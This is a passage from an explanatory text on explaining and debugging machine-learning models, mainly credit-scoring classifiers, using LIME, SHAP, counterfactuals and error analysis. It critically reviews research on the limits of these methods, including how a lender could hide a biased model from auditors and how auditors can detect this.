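The noise comes from the invented rows, which differ each time the program runs. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but it is still only one draw. Drawing more rows is a better remedy. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients then converge, though to values that still depend on the width and the bins. LIME also draws each feature independently, so it creates the same impossible borrowers as partial dependence plots. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, survey the many variants meant to fix such problems and note that improving one aspect can worsen another, such as speed.

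A user can at least check how well the linear model fits. Hall used LIME on a boosted model of artificial data, choosing cases with a low, a medium and a high prediction. The linear models had R² values of 0.72, 0.57 and 0.40. For the medium case, LIME's model predicted 0.47 and the boosted model predicted 0.30. Hall recommends always checking the fit, and takes a poor fit as a sign of strong nonlinearity or interactions near the case.

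An approximate explanation can still reveal a serious fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

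### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the gains of cooperation among the players in a game. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied it to predictions in 2010, treating features as the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods and software based on the same rule.

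Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term in square brackets is the amount that feature i adds when S is already known. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that feature i adds over all orderings.

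The two features in the example can be added in two orders. Suppose an absent feature takes its low-risk value, so the starting point is an applicant with neither problem. Late payment raises the prediction from 0.10 to 0.30 if it is added first and from 0.20 to 0.60 if it is added second, an average increase of 0.30. Card use adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, an average of 0.20. The two averages add up to 0.50, the difference between the prediction and the starting point, and each includes half of the extra 0.20 from the interaction.

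Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If a model is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two.

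Lundberg and Lee use a different list of properties that leads to the same formula. One, consistency, requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set as before. Another, local accuracy, is their name for efficiency, which LIME does not guarantee. In the example, with a very large width, LIME's linear model predicts 0.55 for the applicant, while the black box predicts 0.60.

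### What "absent" means

The axioms determine how to divide v among the features, but they don't define v. An ordinary model needs a value for every feature, so someone has to decide how to replace the absent ones. This table shows three choices for the same model and applicant.

| Meaning of "absent" | v, neither known | v, late payment known | v, card use known | v, both known | Value of late payment | Value of card use |
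|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline with neither problem | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average over a background with all four combinations equally common | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Conditional average, when the two problems always occur together | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In the second row, if only the late payment is known, v is the average of 0.30 and 0.60, because half of the background has low card use and half has high. The third row assumes that half of all applicants have both problems and half have neither. A late payment then implies high card use, so v is already 0.60 when only the late payment is known, and adding card use doesn't change it.

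Every row satisfies the axioms, but each explains something different. The fixed baseline explains why the applicant is riskier than someone with a clean record, and the background average explains why they are riskier than a typical applicant. The conditional version measures how much each feature reveals about the prediction, including indirectly through the other feature.

The last two rows also assume different populations. If the two problems always occur together but the program draws absent values from the background without regard to the known ones, late payment gets 0.15 and card use 0.10. This calculation uses the model's predictions for combinations that never occur. The conditional version avoids those combinations, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If the model used only late payments and predicted 0.60 with one and 0.10 without, card use would still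 get 0.125 because it always occurs with a late payment.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages, but these are hard to estimate with many features, so their general-purpose method assumes the features are independent. People who cite the definition may therefore be looking at values that measure something different.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions. None made analysts more accurate, although several made them more confident. One version restricts the background to rows with particular outputs, so a lender could compare a rejected applicant only with people it would approve. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) replaces the average prediction. Its v measures how many decision-changing alterations become impossible once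 the features in S are fixed.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The Taiwan credit card data has 23 features, so there are about 8.4 million sets S, and computing v for each may take many predictions. Some models don't need this computation. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. For a GAM without pairwise terms, the centred curves give the Shapley values on the log-odds scale, with the training data as background.

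KernelSHAP works for any model. It samples sets of features, estimates v for each by filling in the absent features from background rows, and fits a linear model to the results, with one 0-or-1 input per feature for "known" or "absent". This is LIME's kind of regression with different weights. A set of s features out of n gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the linear model to match both exactly. With 23 features, the 23 sets of size one carry six times as much weight in total as the 1.35 million sets of size eleven.

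In the two-feature example with the fixed baseline, the linear model must start at 0.10 and end at 0.60, so its coefficients must add up to 0.50. The single-feature predictions alone would give coefficients of 0.20 for late payment and 0.10 for card use, which add up to only 0.30. The two single-feature sets have the same weight, so least squares splits the missing 0.20 equally and returns 0.30 and 0.20, the Shapley values. With many features, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the feature sets, so its results vary from run to run.

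TreeSHAP computes exact values for decision trees and sums of trees. Because the values are additive, it can explain each tree separately and add the results. It follows the applicant's branch when a split uses a known feature, and when the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. Many sets of known features lead to the same paths, so TreeSHAP can handle them together. Vidal and Ferry explain that this takes polynomial time, whereas the time needed to list every set doubles with each added feature.

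The "exact" answer again depends on what "absent" means, and here it also depends on the layout of the tree. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, 400 have both problems, 400 have neither, and 100 have each problem alone. One tree splits on late payments first and another splits on card use first, but both make the predictions in the example. For the applicant with both problems, the first tree gives late payments 0.205 and card use 0.065. The second gives them 0.10 and 0.17, so the main reason for the score switches from late payments to card use even though the predictions are the same. A different version of TreeSHAP takes the absent values from background rows and gives 0.16 and 0.11 for both trees.

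### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x) and x′ in F

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is the altered record, d measures the size of the change and F is the set of allowed records. Someone has to choose d, for example by deciding how much extra debt repayment counts as much as another year at the same job. Often d is a sum of squared changes, with a separate weight for each feature.

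In the two-feature example, suppose the lender rejects anyone with a risk above 0.50. Either removing the late payment or reducing card use would get the applicant approved. If the limit is 0.25, removing the late payment is still enough, because the risk falls to 0.20, but reducing card use leaves it at 0.30. The Shapley values are the same in both cases because they explain the score, which doesn't depend on the limit. Changing the feature with the largest value therefore doesn't always reverse the decision.

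Recourse is the ability to get a better decision by changing things within one's power. The applicant can pay down a card balance but can't undo a late payment. To provide recourse, F must exclude changes to fixed traits, decreases in age, and inconsistent records. With a limit of 0.50, the applicant can get approval by using the card less. With a limit of 0.25, no available action is enough, and they can only wait until the late payment no longer counts as recent. The lender helps them more by explaining this than by listing an impossible change.

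The search is easy for a linear model but harder for boosted trees, because their score changes in jumps. Methods that follow the slope of the score can then suggest needlessly large changes or miss a solution. Vidal and Ferry describe exact methods, one of which Vidal helped to develop. That method uses variables to represent the altered record's path through every tree, requires all the paths to fit a single record, and minimises the size of the change. Another method checks whether any allowed change within a given limit reverses the decision, then raises or lowers the limit until it finds the smallest change that works.

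Vidal and Ferry also describe an abductive explanation, which is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. The late payment alone guarantees rejection when the limit is 0.25, but both facts are needed when it is 0.50.

### When the model changes

A suggested change can stop working if the lender retrains its model before the applicant reapplies. Suppose a rejected applicant uses 80% of a $10,000 card limit and is told that the current model would approve them at 50%. They repay $3,000 over six months to reach 50%. Meanwhile, the lender retrains the model on newer data, and the new model would approve them only at 46% or lower, so they are rejected again.

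Minimising the change makes this more likely, because the smallest change that reverses a decision usually ends just across the boundary. The lender could add a safety margin and suggest 40%, but the applicant would then have to repay another $1,000, perhaps unnecessarily. A margin on card use may not help if the new model relies on other features, which can happen even when both models are equally accurate. Vidal and Ferry list robustness to model updates among the properties a counterfactual should have. The lender could also promise to honour its suggestion for a fixed period, which would protect the applicant from changes to the model but leave the lender with the risk that the old model was wrong.

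### From attributions to reason codes

Lenders can use Shapley values or other feature attributions to produce the reason codes they give to rejected applicants. They compute the values for one applicant, keep the features that raised the predicted risk, rank them by how much they raised it, and turn the top few into standard sentences.

Hall did this for a customer in the Taiwan data whose predicted risk was higher than that of 90% of customers. The model was a boosted one with monotonic constraints, and the explanations came from TreeSHAP. The likely reasons for refusing further credit were:

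1. The most recent payment is two months late.
2. The fourth most recent payment is two months late.
3. The third most recent payment amount is NT$0.

The constraints make such a list easier to defend, because the lender will not fault the customer for something the model treats as favourable elsewhere.

The program has to account for each value's sign. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed analysts the four features with the largest values in either direction, along with automatic sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high", which doesn't show which way age moved the score. Including both directions may suit an analyst who wants to see the evidence on both sides, but a rejection letter would be wrong to list age as a reason if it had lowered the applicant's risk.

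The choice of background can also change the list. An applicant's income may be above the average for all applicants but below the average for approved ones, so low income may appear as a reason only when the background is approved applicants. Closely related features can produce overlapping reasons. The customer's first two reasons both concern late payments, and a lender may prefer to add up the values for all the monthly repayment statuses and report a single reason, "recent payment history". When features interact, this sum can differ from the Shapley value calculated by treating the months as one feature.

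Customers also can't learn from reason codes which changes would be enough to get approval. Hall's customer might clear the most recent delay and still be refused because of the other two reasons. To find changes that would be enough, a lender has to run a counterfactual search as well, using the same model and the threshold it applies in practice.

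## When do explanations mislead?

A lender that turns Shapley values into reason codes can misinterpret them even when the software computes them exactly. A large value for income does not necessarily mean that a change in income is likely to change the applicant's score, and a value of zero for age does not necessarily mean that the model ignores age.

### One value, opposite models

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what a user can infer from an attribution about a model's behaviour near one case. Its theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency, measured from the average prediction over a baseline such as the training data. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP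 has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the case.

The problem arises even in a model with a single feature. Suppose the model uses only income, predicts a 0.40 risk of default for an applicant, and predicts 0.30 on average. By completeness, the value for income is the difference, 0.10. Above the applicant's present income, the predicted risk could fall, rise or stay flat. The value is 0.10 in all three cases as long as the average prediction is still 0.30, so the applicant can't use it to work out whether a pay rise would lower the predicted risk.

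The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose a user sees one feature's value and has to say whether the prediction rises or falls as that feature increases within some range around the case. Let p be the user's chance of being right about a model in which it rises, and q the chance for a model in which it falls, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Whatever rule the user follows,

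p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit. The proof shows that for any attribution value and any behaviour near the case, some model has both, because the model's outputs far from the case can be changed until the average matches that value. This requires a baseline with some cases outside the range and a class of models flexible enough to change there, such as neural networks. Linear models are not that flexible, and their attributions do give the right answer.

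Training on real data might rarely produce the least favourable models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each, took 20 test cases, and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find the model's true behaviour. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on the direction of a feature's effect and on whether the model was sensitive to the feature. LIME and the plain gradient (the model's slope at the case) did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on the images.

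The experiments did not include boosted trees, so they don't show how often SHAP would mislead a lender that uses them. Such a lender could also use a monotonic constraint to fix in advance whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

### A zero for the feature that decides

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give examples where SHAP ranks features in what they consider the wrong order. The simplest example has two yes-or-no features and a numeric prediction.

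| First feature | Second feature | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the first feature is 1, so the prediction is 1 whatever the second feature is. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some abductive explanation, a smallest set of facts that guarantees the prediction. Only the first feature is relevant here.

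If all four rows are equally common, the average prediction is 0.75. Learning the first feature's value raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1 if the second is unknown, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is known. The SHAP score is the average of these two changes, which is 0. Learning the second feature's value adds 0.5 if the first is unknown and nothing if the first is known, so its score is 0.25.

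Another example is a classifier with three features. The relevant feature again gets a SHAP score of 0, while the irrelevant ones get 0.08 and −0.5. The classes are the numbers 0, 1, 4 and 7, so one could object that SHAP is averaging numbers that are only labels. To address this objection, Létoffé and colleagues give a third example, a continuous function of two real-valued features, in which the same thing happens.

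They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings in the many publications that rely on SHAP. That seems too strong. A SHAP score measures a feature's contribution to the gap between this prediction and the average, and the second feature does affect the average, since it changes the prediction whenever the first feature is 0. The examples count against SHAP only if the score is meant to show which features determine this prediction. Many people do read it that way, and anyone who changed the second feature because of its higher score would leave the prediction unchanged.

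Their alternative, nuSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 if they don't. In the example, the first feature then gets 1 and the second 0. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of rows, so a feature can seem unnecessary because no sampled row shows that it matters. Létoffé and colleagues used boosted trees on three datasets to compare the top five features under nuSHAP with the five that had the largest SHAP scores. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average overlap was between 0.08 and 0.43, so the two definitions disagree on ordinary data too, not only in invented examples.

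### Rankings that change with the random seed

Retraining a model can change its explanations even when the data stay the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values, and define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
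- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense.)

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. The July and August bills in the Taiwan credit card data are an example. One training run might produce a model that relies more on July's bill, and another run, with a different random seed, might produce one that relies more on August's. A complete ranking has to put one of the months first, and a stable ranking has to put the same month first for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them.

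This proof depends mostly on the assumption that the Rashomon set of nearly equally good models contains two that order the features in opposite ways. The assumption holds if the features are perfectly interchangeable, because swapping them inside any model gives an equally accurate model with the opposite order. Real features are only roughly interchangeable, so how often the order changes has to be measured.

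In gradient boosting, the first tree to split on one of two correlated features captures much of the signal they share, so later trees gain less by splitting on the other. Caraker and colleagues estimate that the model then uses the first feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the second, where ρ is the correlation between the features. This ratio is 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. In their simulations, it was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, so the formula can greatly overstate the effect.

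To measure how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, three or more of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. They found 52 unstable datasets (68%). The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest, which have more pairs and need only one unstable pair to count. The paper's introduction therefore misreads the 68% when it presents the most important feature as changing in two datasets out of three. Caraker and colleagues call the figure conservative because 20 models can miss some instability, but they give the survey's power to detect it as 60% in one place and 32% in another.

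Correlation between features does not by itself make their importance ranking unstable. On loans from Lending Club, applicants' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and no pair of features changed order.

Correlated features of similar importance could cause serious problems for reason codes. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, the main reason for denial depended on which model the lender used.

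Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average each feature's importance over them, and report a tie when two averages are too close to separate statistically. The number of models needed is about

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true gap between two features' importance and σ is how much the gap varies from model to model. With this many models, the averages come out in the right order about 95% of the time. If σ is three times Δ, 25 models are enough, but if it is five times Δ, the lender needs 68. On the Taiwan data, 25 models reduced the average rate of reversals among correlated pairs to 4%, but two of the monthly bills, with a correlation of 0.95, still changed places 16% of the time. In the simulated loan applications, averaging gave every applicant a stable main reason, with a tie between kinds of income for 12% of them.

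The average Shapley values describe what models of this kind tend to rely on, but the lender used only one of the models to reject the applicant. If that model relied mainly on salary, a letter that lists salary and bonus as equally important misdescribes the decision. The lender could avoid this by deploying the average of the 25 models. Shapley values are additive, so the averaged model's values are the averages of the separate models' values. They would describe the deployed model accurately and be much more stable.

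In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a general stability score, 1/(1 + Δ). Δ is the average distance between an explanation and those the same method gives after small changes, such as noise in the inputs, a duplicated feature or a retrained model. They report that SHAP and gradient-based methods were often unstable. A method that returned the same explanation for every applicant would score a perfect 1, so a high score is not evidence of accuracy. Sengupta and colleagues therefore offer the score as a supplement to tests of faithfulness.

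### Models built to fool an explainer

A lender can also mislead an auditor on purpose. In 2019 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to hide a biased model from LIME and SHAP. Both methods query the model with impossible borrowers, created by mixing values from different sources, and a second model can learn to tell these rows from real applicants. The lender then applies a biased rule that uses race to rows that look real, and a harmless rule, based for example on late payments, to all others. The explanation therefore mostly describes the harmless rule, even though real applicants are judged by the biased one.

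With KernelSHAP, the values must still add up to the applicant's real score minus the average, so the bias can't vanish, but it can be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. Suppose a model with 23 features detects every mixed row and gives them all the same score. An applicant's risk is 0.46 above the average, entirely because of race. As KernelSHAP replaces a background row's values with the applicant's one by one, the score changes only at the first step, when the row stops looking real, and at the last, when it becomes the applicant's own. Every feature is equally likely to come first or last, so each gets 0.46/23 = 0.02, and race looks no more important than any other feature.

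*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys this and related problems. One is "fairwashing", in which a company shows auditors a surrogate model that looks fair. Many surrogates may imitate a black box about equally well, so the company can choose one that doesn't use race. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

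However, auditors can look for bias without relying on explanations. They can compare decisions across groups of real applicants, to whom the model still applies the biased rule. They can also take real records and change only race, or a feature that may stand in for it. Most of the altered records will still look real, and a model that treated them as fake would probably treat some genuine applicants as fake too. Explanation methods that generate only realistic records are harder to fool for the same reason, although they can attribute influence to features the model doesn't use. Auditors should also check that the model they examine reproduces the decisions the lender issued, because the lender could submit a different model.

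### What people do with explanations

Even an accurate explanation is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it, or none. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied eight Shapley variants with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 case reviews. Each participant judged whether cases were risky, seeing some with an explanation and some with only the model's score.

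The study found no improvement in accuracy, but its estimates are imprecise. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. For the best variant, the standard error is consistent with a small loss in accuracy or with a gain as large as, say, 80% to 87%. The study therefore rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one. Explanations did not noticeably speed up typical decisions either.

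How much confidence rose depended on the variant. With the conditional variant, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of feeling strongly confident to 61%. With the variant that draws absent values uniformly from the whole range, the odds barely changed (a ratio of 1.02). Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. Their results are consistent with that risk but don't establish it, because accuracy should have fallen if analysts were accepting more of the model's mistakes, and it did not clearly fall.

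The usual computational tests of explanation quality did not predict which variants people found helpful. The variant with a baseline of zero did best on a test that removes the top-ranked features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, but analysts rated it the least clear.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more accurate explanations help people understand a model. The researchers showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch contained an added peak or an added valley. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that supposedly determined the class. For a quarter of the participants the highlight was in the right place, and for the others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the true stretch. After 20 practice rounds with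 feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

A heatmap that was 70% correct was almost useless to participants. It is unclear whether heatmaps that were 85% correct were worse than perfect ones, since the data are compatible with no loss and with a loss of nearly 15 points. Even with perfect heatmaps, fewer than half the participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, and only about half of those could name the pattern. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps.

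Baer and colleagues had to simulate the AI and its explanations to control their accuracy exactly. Real attributions may have errors other than a sideways shift, and someone reading a table of familiar features can use knowledge that the participants lacked. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

### Looking for faults with explanations

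Developers use explanations in debugging to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. LIME revealed such a fault in the classifier that recognised messages about atheism by words in their headers. That fault was easy to recognise because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with atheism, but other faults are harder to recognise.

In 2020, Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced faults into image classifiers and checked whether attributions exposed them. Attributions could reveal that a model relied on an image's background, but they did not reliably identify mislabeled training images. When people had to decide whether a model was defective, they relied mainly on its predictions rather than the attributions.

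In a second study, in 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations in a more realistic situation, where the user doesn't know what fault to look for. They trained models that demonstrably relied on an artificial signal in the images. The explanations they tested were ineffective at revealing it, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to the signal in models that did not use it. A developer who finds nothing suspicious in a set of heatmaps therefore has little reason to conclude that the model is sound.

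The concern also applies to tabular data. A developer checking for a spurious feature needs to know whether the model is sensitive to it, but SHAP did only about as well as guessing at this in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments.

### Asking a precise question

Once a developer can state the question exactly, they can often answer it by querying the model. Suppose they want to know whether a feature has any effect within a range of width δ around one case. Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying n random values in that range and reporting an effect if the output ever changes. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects any effect of at least ε with a probability of at least

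1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the steepest slope the model can have. If L is 1, five queries have a 92% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 in the output within a range of 0.05. The cost grows exponentially when several features may have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. That is feasible for most tabular models, but a developer still needs to suspect the right features first.

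Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that researchers should judge an explanation by how much it improves a specific decision. They first calculate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the available information. When deciding whether to perform a biopsy, an ideal decision-maker with chest X-rays and patient records could do about 25% better than the best score achievable without looking at the individual patient. If the possible gain had been close to zero, no explanation could have helped, and a user study would have been pointless.

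They also prove that an explanation computed from a case's features and prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. It can help only people who can't extract all the information themselves. This may be partly why the fraud analysts did no better with explanations, since they already had the case details and the model's score. But the proof assumes that the decision-maker knows how features, predictions and outcomes are related. A developer debugging a model doesn't know this, so they can still learn something new from an explanation.

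Defenders of attribution methods can also reply that some apparent failures accurately reflect the model or the data. Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP computes the right values for each of their models. The rankings differ because the models differ, and a lender that sees the rankings change learns that the data can't separate the two features. An explanation that looks wrong may also accurately describe a faulty model. A doctor who dismissed an attribution because it showed asthma lowering the risk of death from pneumonia would have missed the model's most important fault.

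## How are accuracy problems found and fixed?

Explanations and targeted queries work best when a developer already suspects a particular fault. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare these tools to a doctor's. An X-ray shows a fracture and a heart monitor shows an irregular rhythm, but neither shows that the patient is healthy. Debugging also includes broader checks that can reveal faults nobody suspected. It makes sense to check the data first, because bad data can distort every later check.

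### Checking the data

Leakage means that a feature contains information about the outcome that nobody would have when making the prediction. For example, the two features in the heart attack study reflected a diagnosis. To find such features, a developer can check when each value was recorded and closely examine any feature that predicts the outcome suspiciously well by itself.

Test data can leak into a model more subtly. Hall used all 30,000 customers in the Taiwan credit card data to choose the directions of his monotonic constraints, and the 9,054 test customers to choose his decision threshold, so his test results are probably slightly too good. Keeping a third set of rows unused until the end avoids this problem.

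Duplicates, even inexact ones, cause a similar problem when one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data. Hall (2020) lists the customers for whom another of his models made its worst false predictions of default. Two are married women aged 41 with graduate degrees, a limit of NT$110,000 and a bill of NT$150 every month. From September back to April, one has the repayment statuses 2, 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 and the other has 3, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7. The second series is the first shifted back a month, with a 3 added for September, so the two rows may describe the same account at different dates.

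Another list in the same notebook shows why developers should compare codes with the raw data. It contains customers who defaulted although the model predicted they would pay. Hall labels the undefined status −2 "no consumption", but one customer with that status in all six months had bills ranging from NT$750 to NT$65,993. She apparently paid each bill from April to August in full the following month, and defaulted only after the September bill.

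Labels can be wrong too. Confident learning, a method developed by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, flags labels that contradict a model's confident predictions for rows it did not train on. The threshold for a confident prediction of a class is the average predicted probability of that class among rows with that label. If customers labelled as payers have an average predicted chance of paying of 84%, then a defaulter label is a suspected error when the customer's predicted chance of paying is higher than that.

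In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues applied confident learning to ten well-known test sets, mostly of images and text. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and human reviewers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The method suits credit data less well, because a surprising label there often describes something that really happened. Hall's 62-tree model gave one customer a 99.2% chance of paying, but he defaulted. Confident learning would probably flag his record, though he may have defaulted because he lost his job. Deleting all such records would make the model underestimate the risk that similar customers will default.

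### Comparing with a simpler model

A benchmark model shows whether the main model's complexity is worthwhile. Hall's benchmark, a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, had a log loss of 0.461 on the test customers, compared with 0.426 for the 62-tree model.

However, that benchmark had to treat the repayment codes as evenly spaced numbers. In his teaching notebook, Hall treated them as separate categories, and the benchmark scored 0.440 while a boosted model scored 0.432. The comparison is rough because the notebooks split the data differently, but much of the complex model's lead seems to have come from the way the benchmark had to treat the codes.

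The next step is to study the cases that only the complex model gets wrong. Hall found 502 of them among the 9,054 test customers. In all but ten, the boosted model predicted default but the customer paid. Many of these accounts were almost inactive, and half had a September bill below NT$415.

The models disagree partly because their thresholds differ. Hall counted a boosted prediction above 25% as a default but used a threshold of 30% for the benchmark. Using 30% for both would remove about half of the 502 cases, because those customers had boosted predictions below 30%. The boosted model would also catch fewer defaulters, 54% instead of 61%. A developer should also count the cases where only the benchmark is wrong before blending the models or using the simpler one for some customers.

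### Studying the residuals

A residual is normally the true outcome minus the prediction, but Hall used each customer's log loss. The largest was 4.83, about eleven times the average, and belonged to the defaulter the model had given a 99.2% chance of paying. Most of the other large residuals belonged to people with excellent payment records who suddenly defaulted. The features don't include income or other debts, so the model may have had no way to predict these defaults.

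Grouping the errors by PAY_0, the repayment status in September, shows a sharper pattern.

| PAY_0 | Defaulted | Model was right | Payers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12.4% | 85.7% | 3.9% |
| −1 | 16.8% | 80.5% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 12.1% | 86.4% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 32.5% | 45.7% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 70.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 74.8% | 100% |

The model flagged every customer who was at least two months late. Among customers with a status of 0 or below, it missed between 73% and 88% of the defaulters. Its overall accuracy was 78.2%, almost the same as the 78.1% it would have scored by predicting "no default" for every customer.

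Hall concludes that the model relies too heavily on PAY_0 and has learned little about customers with a status above 1, probably because there are few of them. The table only partly supports this. The actual default rate more than doubles between one month late and two, so a good model should react strongly to PAY_0. The 45.7% accuracy at one month late is also partly due to the threshold. About a third of these customers default, and a 25% threshold makes sense for a lender that loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a good customer. Such a lender would be right to reject this group even though most of them would pay.

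Developers can also fit a small decision tree to the residuals. If the tree can predict the residuals on new rows, the model has missed a pattern. Hall fitted one tree to customers who defaulted and another to those who paid, and each tree explained about 89% of the variation in log loss. He took this as a sign that the model had missed strong patterns.

Hall's tree does not show that the model makes systematic errors. It was fit to the log loss of customers who paid, which is −log(1 − p) and so depends only on the prediction p. The tree therefore shows only that a small tree can imitate the model. One of its rules picks out customers who were at least two months late in September, were also late in earlier months, and had a small August bill. Hall suggests treating the model as probably wrong when a new customer matches this rule, but the rule came only from people who paid, and most customers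 that late default. Fitting one tree to the outcome minus the prediction, with payers and defaulters together, would avoid the problem.

Hall also used Shapley values to divide the log loss among the features. Three features, including the August repayment status, mattered more to the loss than to the predictions, and he suggests trying a model without them. But he averaged the sizes of the values, ignoring their signs, so a feature that greatly reduces the loss would rank as high as one that increases it just as much.

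### Searching for weak slices

A model can be right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on a slice with 5% of the customers, if it is right about 91.6% of the time on the rest. A developer who thinks of the slice can test it directly, but 23 features have far too many combinations to check by hand.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines error slice discovery as finding groups whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin and whose members have something recognisable in common. The search needs data held back from training, because a flexible model may make almost no mistakes on the data it was trained on.

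Liu, Rosen and Suganthan (2022), in *AutoSlicer*, describe a search program developed at Google. In their experiments, it worked roughly as follows.

1. It divided each numeric feature into ten bins, so that a condition might be "aged 21 to 26".
2. It measured the model's accuracy on every slice with one condition, then on slices with two and three.
3. It resampled the data 20 times to estimate how much each slice's accuracy varies by chance. From this it calculated a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the slice were no different from the rest.
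4. It reported slices with a p-value below 0.01 and did not divide them further.

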